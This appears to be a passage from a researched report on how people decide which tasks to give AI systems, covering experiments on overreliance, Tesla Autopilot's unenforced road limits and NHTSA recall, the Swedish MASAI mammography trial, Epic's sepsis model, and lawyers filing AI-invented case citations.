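Users may give an AI system a task it does badly because they don't know its limits, in which case better information would help. Or they may know the limits and delegate the task anyway because they are tired, in a hurry or hoping for the best. Changing their behavior would then require changing something else, such as the consequences they face for a mistake or the effort needed to avoid one.

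To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record what people believe about a system and then watch how they use it. Few experiments do both. In one that did, by Biswas and colleagues, belief and behaviour were only loosely connected. In the camouflage experiments, most participants who knew that the aid outperformed them used it too little. It is harder to establish whether people also knowingly use AI where it is weak.

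### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a training overview. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from this experiment.

About half of the participants, 385 people, did up to 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as inventing shoes for neglected markets, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well from simple prompts.

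The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers had adapted and retested until GPT-4 got it wrong. Each consultant had to advise a chief executive which of three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed complete on its own. A consultant who just pasted the instructions and documents into GPT-4 would probably get the wrong recommendation.

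| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Of every 100 consultants who would have solved the business case alone, a net 16 got it wrong when they used GPT-4, or 29 when they also had the training. Graders who did not know the right answer found the memos written with GPT-4 more coherent, even when they recommended the wrong brand. The wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 out of 10, compared with about 6 for correct memos written without it, so a manager who judged the memos by how well they argued would have preferred many of the wrong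 ones.

The fall in correct answers comes from a single case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. They acknowledge this limitation. The case shows how consultants behaved when the AI was wrong, but not how often it would have been wrong in their ordinary work. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a current model might well solve the case.

### What the consultants had been told

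It is unclear whether the consultants didn't know that GPT-4 was weak at such cases or didn't act on what they knew. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked the consultants how familiar they were with AI, but do not report whether they expected GPT-4 to get this case right. The researchers mostly attribute the errors to not knowing, arguing that where the frontier lies is not obvious even to people doing familiar work. Dell'Acqua gave a different explanation in an interview with MIT's business school, saying that consultants would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends" (Somers, *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity*).

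The consultants had reasons to take care. The bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonuses, the researchers commended the top 20% to their supervisors, and nobody earned anything extra by finishing early. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were free to ignore it, but 97.6% used it at least once.

The training results also don't show whether users act on the limits they know. According to the published paper, the training consisted of videos and documents that illustrated effective ways to use the tool. The paper does not mention any instruction about what GPT-4 did badly. On the shoe tasks, the trained consultants did slightly better work than those given GPT-4 without training. On the business case, they were 10.6 percentage points less likely to be right, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level and could be chance. They also spent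 significantly less time on the case. The training may have encouraged them to rely on GPT-4 more without helping them see when to stop.

According to the BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's research arm, even participants who had been warned that GPT-4 might give wrong answers "did not challenge its output". The paper does not mention this warning. But "did not challenge" is too strong as a description of everyone. At least 60% of the consultants in each group recommended the right brand, so unless GPT-4 had given them the right answer, they must have rejected or corrected its advice.

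The institute also reports that people did best on the creative work when they did not try to improve what GPT-4 had written, but that they needed to question its output on the business case. A consultant who does both kinds of work would have to switch between these habits, often without any sign that the kind of work had changed.

### Using AI more than people say they would

People may also depart from their own plans about when to use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with 2,691 participants in total. The tasks all took under five minutes. The easier ones included finding the spelling mistake in a sentence and adding 27 and 56, and each had a harder version, such as adding seven numbers.

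One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks on a page with a GPT-4o chatbot, and used it for 47%. The gap was larger for the easier versions of the tasks, where the first group chose AI 20% of the time and the second used it 38% of the time. For five of the tasks, an average of only 2.3% of the first group said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group did.

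These were different people, so the study does not show that any individual broke a resolution. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent the chatbot even one message as a user, including people who were only curious or wanted to check their own answer. The chatbot was also directly below the answer box, which made it more tempting to use than one in another app.

Still, a user who restricts AI to certain tasks relies on her future self to keep to the restriction. In the study, 80% of people's choices for the easier tasks were to work alone, but people did only 62% of the tasks that way, as if nearly a quarter of those intentions had lapsed. Suppose the user in the earlier example, with 70 strong tasks and 30 weak ones, sorts them perfectly but lapses at the same rate on the weak ones. She delegates about 7 of them, and her error rate rises from 2% to about 6%. Real users might lapse less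 often, because Yu's participants had no reason to think the chatbot would get 27 plus 56 wrong.

One reason for the extra use may be that people expect AI to save more time than it does. The second study compared one group's expectations with the times other participants took.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

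People predicted their own speed well but thought AI would be twice as fast as it was. On the easier versions, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Participants spent most of the time writing prompts, even though they copied 41% of them straight from the instructions. They expected a highly intelligent person to save them only about 11 seconds, so they did not overestimate human help in the same way.

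This is a failure to judge what each option is worth, the second of the three failures that Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce described. But participants who worked with AI did rate their effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale, though people had expected a drop of 0.90. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion study of 1,237 people, also found that AI made simple tasks feel easier without making them quicker. Some participants may therefore have had a sensible reason to use AI, like the employee in Gans's model who delegates to spare herself work.

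Professionals can be wrong about speed too. In a 2025 trial by METR, which Yu and colleagues cite, AI assistance slowed professional software developers by 19%, contrary to expectations. Coding tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared. But developers who trusted their expectations in 2025 would have had no reason to stop using AI for work it was slowing down.

### How one use leads to another

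Yu's third study tested whether experience would correct people's expectations. Participants first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The AI-first group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI again took longer.

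People who worked alone first used AI no less than the questionnaire group did. The difference therefore came from those who had started with AI, and practice at working unaided would not obviously have prevented it.

Yu and colleagues warn that this could become a cycle in which use leads to more use. But they measured only the next two tasks, and they acknowledge that the effect could be inertia, with people carrying on as they had begun. Even inertia would be a problem for task scoping. If the shopkeeper has a chatbot translate emails all morning, she may be more likely to ask it to calculate her sales tax in the afternoon because the chat window is already open.

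### Misjudging one's own ability

To delegate well, users need to know their own limits as well as the AI system's. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a 2022 study by Fügener and colleagues found that people misjudged what they knew and delegated knowledge work to AI poorly, whereas AI assessed its own knowledge and delegated work to people efficiently.

For example, suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on every task, and a user knows this. She is right 90% of the time on half of her 100 tasks and 50% of the time on the rest. If she can tell which tasks she does well, she does those herself and delegates the rest, and 80 of the results are right. If she can't tell, and delegates half of the tasks at random, only 70 are right, which is no better than doing them all herself, even though she knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

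People are sometimes better than machines at this kind of judgement. The scientists in *SciPredict* could tell which experimental results they were likely to predict correctly, while the language models could not. But the scientists were specialists who worked without AI, and using AI may make self-assessment harder. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes research in which people who used ChatGPT for logical reasoning overestimated how well they had done. Someone who takes credit for the AI's right answers may not realise how much of the work she can no longer check.

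### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments with 1,372 people, based on a test whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known question from the original version of the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

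Participants could consult an AI assistant, and did so in more than half of the trials. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed it to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made them more confident, even after it had made mistakes.

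Surrender is not always a bad policy. On these figures, access to the assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time:

25p > 15(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the assistant is right. Most people now use AI systems that answer far more than 37.5% of short puzzles correctly, so following them blindly would usually beat working alone. This habit is a problem for task scoping because it does harm on tasks where p is low, and users who follow blindly don't adjust for the lower p.

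In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for individual answers and gave them feedback. This changed how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy. People were more likely to accept the assistant's answers without scrutiny if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less, or scored lower on tests of reasoning.

None of these people knew of a limit they could act on. Feedback could teach them that the assistant made mistakes, but not which of its next answers would be wrong. So the experiment is better evidence that people accept plausible answers without checking them than that they ignore limits they have learned.

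### Noticing errors and leaving them in

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating knowledge from action, because its participants could see the writing assistant's mistakes. The researchers asked 48 people with little experience of such tools to write a job cover letter. When participants pressed the tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had inserted a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

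Half the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model generated suggestions and the software filtered them. The second group scored higher on questions about how the assistant worked, and the researchers expected them to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write cleaner letters.

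Instead, their letters contained more mistakes for their length, a moderate effect (d = 0.67, or two-thirds of a standard deviation). They also accepted more flawed suggestions per word, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions. Both groups' letters were about equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

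In interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. Some avoided the flawed ones, while others accepted them and fixed them afterwards. Judging by the letters, some also accepted mistakes and left them in, though nobody described doing so. They may have missed those mistakes, or cared more about a suggestion's content than its grammar. They had 20 minutes to finish, so leaving a few errors could have been reasonable.

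Rismani and colleagues suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much, but the evidence is thin. In a pilot with eight people, those who had learned how it worked accepted flawed suggestions at half the rate of the others, the opposite of the main result. Also, 67% of the group with the shorter video happened to be native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained which suggestions people accepted, but they do not report the same check for mistakes in the finished letters, where fluency in English could matter more.

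The longer video also taught people how the assistant produced text, but not where it failed. Someone can understand how a language model continues a sentence without knowing that two in five suggestions will contain an error. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that technical explanations improve oversight, but it is weaker evidence about the value of learning a system's capability boundary. Mozannar's course taught people where the AI was weak, and they did better on the traffic-light task.

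### General and specific warnings

A warning that an AI system can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it does not help a user decide which answers to distrust. Even a user who believes the warning may have no good reason to act differently.

In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the system gets 2% of the strong tasks and 50% of the weak ones wrong. Suppose that the user loses 20 minutes to each uncaught error, and that a check takes 5 minutes and always finds the error. With a general warning, she knows only that the system is wrong 16.4% of the time. She loses an average of 3.3 minutes per unchecked answer, which is less than the 5 minutes a check takes, so she sensibly checks nothing. With a specific warning, she knows which 30 tasks are weak. Leaving one of those answers unchecked would lose her 10 minutes on average, so she checks all 30.

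| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 328 | 328 |
| Everything | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Only the weak tasks | 150 | 28 | 178 |

BCG's consultants may have reasoned this way if they ignored a general warning, since GPT-4 was good at much of their work. The same warning would be worth heeding if errors wasted more time. If each error wasted 40 minutes, this user should check everything, even if she can't tell which tasks the AI does well.

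In experiments with specific warnings, Mozannar's course and Cabrera's notes each helped with some tasks but not others. A warning is easier to act on when it comes with an alternative, such as doing the task by hand or passing it to a colleague.

Somers reports that Dell'Acqua and his co-author Katherine Kellogg recommended that offices give workers an introductory period to learn where the AI does well and badly and get feedback on their own performance. This resembles Mozannar's course more than it does the training in Dell'Acqua and Kellogg's experiment.

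### Incentives and forced reflection

Making mistakes more expensive can change behaviour when users can tell which tasks are risky. In the assembly-line game, where mistakes cost money, workers learned which of Marvin's answers to reject. Shaw and Nave's participants also had money at stake, but there was no pattern of errors for them to learn.

Costs can also affect how people delegate. Yao describes a 2026 study by Wang and Lee of 1.8 million prompts, in which users who could see what their use cost switched from letting the model search for a solution to guiding it with detailed prompts. Employers could similarly show staff how long each AI-assisted task actually takes. That would address the mistaken expectations in Yu's study more directly than a warning about accuracy.

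Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Product features that do this are called cognitive forcing functions. For example, a product might require users to enter their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), which Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, concluded that such features can reduce overreliance.

Users may be more likely to catch an AI's errors if they form their own answer first. In a 2023 study that Yao cites, physicians reflected more critically on a system's output when it conflicted with their own assessment than when it agreed. A user who has no assessment of her own can't notice a conflict. If BCG's consultants had chosen a brand before they opened GPT-4, about 84 in 100 would have started with the right answer, and a different recommendation from GPT-4 would have given them a reason to reread the interviews.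 The other 16 would have started with a wrong answer, and agreement from GPT-4 might have reassured them.

But answering first gives up much of the benefit of delegation. The consultants took 38 minutes to solve the case alone, so solving it first and then consulting GPT-4 would have saved them no time. Answering first may also replace too much reliance on AI with too little. In the camouflage experiments, the participants who answered before they saw the aid's answer were the ones who later preferred their own answers to those of a better aid.

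A rough answer may be enough for some tasks. Before the shopkeeper asks her chatbot for a sales tax total, she could estimate it from her takings in a few seconds. She would then notice a total that was ten times too high, but not one that was slightly too high because the chatbot had taxed exempt goods.

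## How well limits fixed by products and procedures have held

A product or workplace procedure can keep people within a system's limits even if they don't know those limits or are tempted to ignore them, but only if it enforces the limits rather than just describing them. For years, Tesla sold a steering system that was designed for one kind of road, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

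Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which drivers enter and leave by ramps, unless the car was also using a separate feature for city streets. Autosteer would not start in some unsuitable conditions, but being off the highway did not by itself prevent it from starting.

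In April 2019, George McGee's Model S went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes the verdict as a sign that the jurors agreed, although they put two-thirds of the blame on McGee. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to overturn the award in February 2026.

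### Where the Autopilot crashes happened

Many crashes would still have happened if Autosteer had been restricted to highways. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas using it had hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven cases with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash.

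NHTSA also analysed 106 crashes of various kinds. The main factor seemed to be use in conditions that the owner's manual warned about, such as roads other than highways, rain or ice, in about a quarter of them, and a driver's inadequate response in about half. Restricting Autosteer to highways would therefore have removed the main cause of fewer than a quarter of these crashes, though it might have prevented some of the others.

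NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half, for example because the other driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. The remaining 467 included 211 collisions with something in the Tesla's path, 13 of them fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for 109 of these 211 collisions. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109, and at least ten seconds before impact in 19 of those 59.

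Besides the limit on road type, Autopilot needed a driver who was watching. The product enforced that limit poorly too, since these drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" contributed, since other manufacturers used words like "assist".

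The investigation could not establish how often Autopilot crashed per mile, because Tesla's cars mostly reported crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off. Airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to police in the United States.

### What the recall changed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the vehicles it had built for the American market with Autosteer. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send the cars new software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

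- an optional setting under which a driver who overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks
- larger and higher warnings on the screens of two models

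None of these prevents a driver from using Autosteer on the wrong kind of road. NHTSA had listed off-highway use as one of the problems, and Tesla responded by checking driver attention more strictly off the highway.

NHTSA closed the first investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of crashes in cars with the new software.

| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2023 | With the new software, to April 2024 |
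|---|---|---|
| Hit something in the car's path | 211 | 9 |
| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 6 |
| Left the lane after the driver accidentally turned off Autosteer | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries in the 20 later crashes. The counts can't show whether the recall reduced the crash rate, because the periods differ and the later figures were preliminary. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software, which would allow a fairer comparison.

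In its own tests, its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the old and new software began to warn an inattentive driver. The setting meant to alert drivers who had accidentally switched off Autosteer was off by default in recalled cars, and a driver could change it while driving.

### The position in 2026

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the recalled cars had the new software by the end of 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about whether the software worked. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reported in 2024 that the agency could make Tesla limit where Autopilot operates, but the agency does not appear to have done so.

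Tesla's marketing has changed more than the limits. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla then sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the DMV had never proved that the names confused anyone.

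*Autopilot debate* (electrive, 2026) reports that new Teslas in North America have come with only cruise control as standard since 23 January 2026. Buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla also intends for city streets. The highway limit, which Tesla never enforced, therefore no longer matters to most new buyers, though drivers must still supervise the system constantly.

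NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects when glare, fog or other conditions have reduced visibility and warns the driver in time (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). That investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. A separate one concerns reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road.

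Fatal crashes continue, though their causes are often unclear. In August 2026, a Model Y crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Model Y's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla had told NHTSA the car's driver assistance was engaged. Tesla's report doesn't establish which system was on or whether it caused the crash.

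### Cars that work only in certain places

A robotaxi company can enforce a geographical limit completely. Waymo's cars have no human driver and accept trips only within a service area that the company has mapped and tested, so passengers can't take them outside it. Kusano and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles of the cars' driving in four American cities (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads in those cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The first figure is imprecise because serious crashes are rare.

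The service area is only one possible reason for the difference between this record and Autopilot's. Waymo's cars carry more sensors and don't depend on a bored person to take over within seconds. A company fleet is also easier to maintain and update than millions of private cars. The study covered city streets but not motorways, where Tesla's drivers used Autosteer most appropriately. Nobody tested the same Waymo cars outside their service areas.

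Driver-assistance systems that work only on mapped highways are a closer comparison, because they too need an attentive driver. General Motors said in 2025 that customers had driven 700 million miles with its Super Cruise system without a reported crash attributed to the technology. That wording could leave out crashes blamed on the driver. Ford's BlueCruise also allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways, but in early 2024 two Fords using it on roads where Ford allowed it hit stationary cars at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died.

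So a map can keep drivers from using a system on unsuitable roads, but they can still stop paying attention where its use is allowed. NHTSA found Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a permissive system. It based this finding on the designs and the circumstances of crashes rather than on a simple comparison of crash rates. Most other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly through customer claims, so their totals were not comparable with Tesla's.

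A service area can also contain situations that a car handles badly. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, limiting the cars to one city would not solve the problem, because there are schools throughout the city.

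### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden built a limit on AI into the procedure of a breast-cancer screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, because one may miss a cancer. The trial tested whether software could select the mammograms that needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with a program called Transpara. The program scored each woman's images for cancer risk. One radiologist read the images with lower scores, and two read the images in a high-risk group, which the protocol expected to be about a tenth of the total. For the riskiest 1%, the radiologists were to call the woman back for more tests unless the program was obviously wrong. They could also see the risk scores and the program's marks on suspicious areas.

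Hernström and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
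| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, and the programme found 29% more cancers. But higher detection alone would not have shown that removing the second reader was safe, because some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women, and a single reader could still have missed a dangerous one. Such misses would tend to appear as interval cancers, so the researchers waited two years to count them.

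The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse than standard screening, and the result met that test. It does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, nor does it separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of the marks that helped radiologists find tumours.

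### What differed from Autosteer

The Swedish programme gave its software a much smaller task than Tesla gave Autosteer, and it left users less to decide.

| | Autosteer before the recall | Transpara in MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whatever road, weather and traffic the driver took it into | Breast X-rays, from one type of machine |
| How the limit worked | The manual told drivers where to use it | A score set in advance determined the number of readers |
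| Changes to the system | Tesla could update cars remotely | The trial used version 1.7 throughout |
| Protection when the system was wrong | A driver had to notice, sometimes within seconds | At least one radiologist read every mammogram |
| Measurement of results | Reported crashes, with gaps in the data | Cancers found and missed in two randomly chosen groups |

These things all differed at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The protection in the fourth row may have mattered a great deal. When Transpara wrongly scored a cancer as low risk, the woman lost the second radiologist's reading but still had the first's. That radiologist had a case to judge, whereas an Autosteer driver could go for hours with nothing to do. The radiologist might still have been less careful after seeing a low score, and the count of interval cancers was a check on that too.

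The trial took place in one region of Sweden, with one program and fairly experienced radiologists. A fixed threshold ensures that everyone applies the same rule, but that rule may work less well, or fail, at a clinic that has different machines or installs a newer version of Transpara.

### A sepsis alarm that failed in other hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model calculated a score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Like the Swedish software, it did a narrow task, and staff did not have to decide case by case when to use it.

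Epic developed its sepsis model on records from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. When Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, it scored 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, it would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 stays that did.

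Some alerts would also have given doctors information they already had. Only 183 of the patients the system correctly identified had not received antibiotics promptly, and staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts to find each one.

Changing the threshold could not have fixed this, because the model was too poor at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but produced even more false alarms, and a higher one would have done the opposite.

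Differences between hospitals probably explain only part of the gap. Epic had relied on billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two tests partly measured different things. But a 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network found that the model did worse at hospitals where patients had more sepsis, other illnesses or cancer. A hospital could therefore have followed Epic's instructions exactly and still got poor results because of the patients it treated.

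Conditions can also change within the same hospitals. When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, daily sepsis alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Covid can cause some of the same signs as sepsis, so some alerts may have identified seriously ill patients. But staff faced more than twice the rate of alerts they were used to, even though the software had not changed.

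Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relies less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch that Michigan found, but each hospital still has to check for missed cases and false alarms, and check again when its mix of patients changes.

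Hospitals also gained some rights to information in January 2025, when a federal rule began requiring makers of certified health-record software to tell customers how they had tested the predictive tools they supplied, including any testing on outside data. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping the requirement, to reduce the burden on developers.

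## How well limits left to users have held

Lawyers, patients and people who use AI agents mostly decide for themselves which tasks to give AI. The fullest public record of their mistakes comes from law, because a judge who finds that a lawyer has cited a case that AI invented may write a decision about it.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" One of the lawyers said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. But according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the judge found that both had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance", and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

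The case became famous, so lawyers who later made the same mistake had less excuse. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions dealing with invented citations and other false material from AI. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Most of the people who filed this material had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) that involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose steeply:

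| Year | American entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

About 97% of these entries date from 2025 or 2026. The American Bar Association had already advised managing lawyers, in a 2024 opinion on AI, to set clear policies, and had said that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers were also using AI more, so the rise doesn't prove that warnings had no effect. In one survey that Hicks cites, the share of law firms' summer trainees who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year.

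Some lawyers kept citing invented cases after a judge had warned them personally. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer's reply contained another false citation. She warned him, but he then filed a brief that cited another invented case. He had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. His client lost the case by default, and the judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 in another lawyer's fees and costs.

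Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer promised the state's supreme court he would not cite invented cases again, then cited some "at the end of the very next sentence". He knew about the limit but did not act on it. Other lawyers have told courts that they were short of time.

Judges' offices have made the same mistake. A law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used AI to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. In October 2026, an appeals court gave the case to a different judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

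### An easy check that people skipped

Looking up a citation takes little time or skill, and anyone can search a large collection of American court decisions for free. Judged by how easy the results are to check, finding cases should therefore be a fairly safe task to delegate to AI. The lawyers' main failure was skipping the check that would have made it safe.

The chance of needing that check has also gone up and down. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had successive versions of ChatGPT write legal documents and measured how many of the citations were false. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one, assuming each citation is equally likely to be false and errors occur independently.

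| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 | about 25% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 74% |

A lawyer who stopped checking citations in 2024 because they were nearly always real would have missed errors in the later model's citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so she would have had more to check and recognised fewer of them.

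Software made for lawyers makes mistakes too, so using only those products may limit the risk but does not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. In Charlotin's database, 117 of the American entries involving lawyers name the tool, and Vaquill estimates that 30 to 40 of those name a legal product.

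Some errors take longer to find, because a lawyer may cite a real case that doesn't support the point, and somebody has to read the case to discover that. AI can do part of this work. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to legal databases caught 84% of the citation errors, but only 53% of the wrong page references. Judging by its overall score, roughly three in five of its warnings were false alarms, so a lawyer who used it would still have had many citations to check.

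### People without a lawyer

A lawyer who distrusts AI can do the research herself, but many people without a lawyer can't. Some don't know that AI can invent cases, and they often can't afford the commercial databases. Telling them not to use AI for legal research may mean they can't cite any cases.

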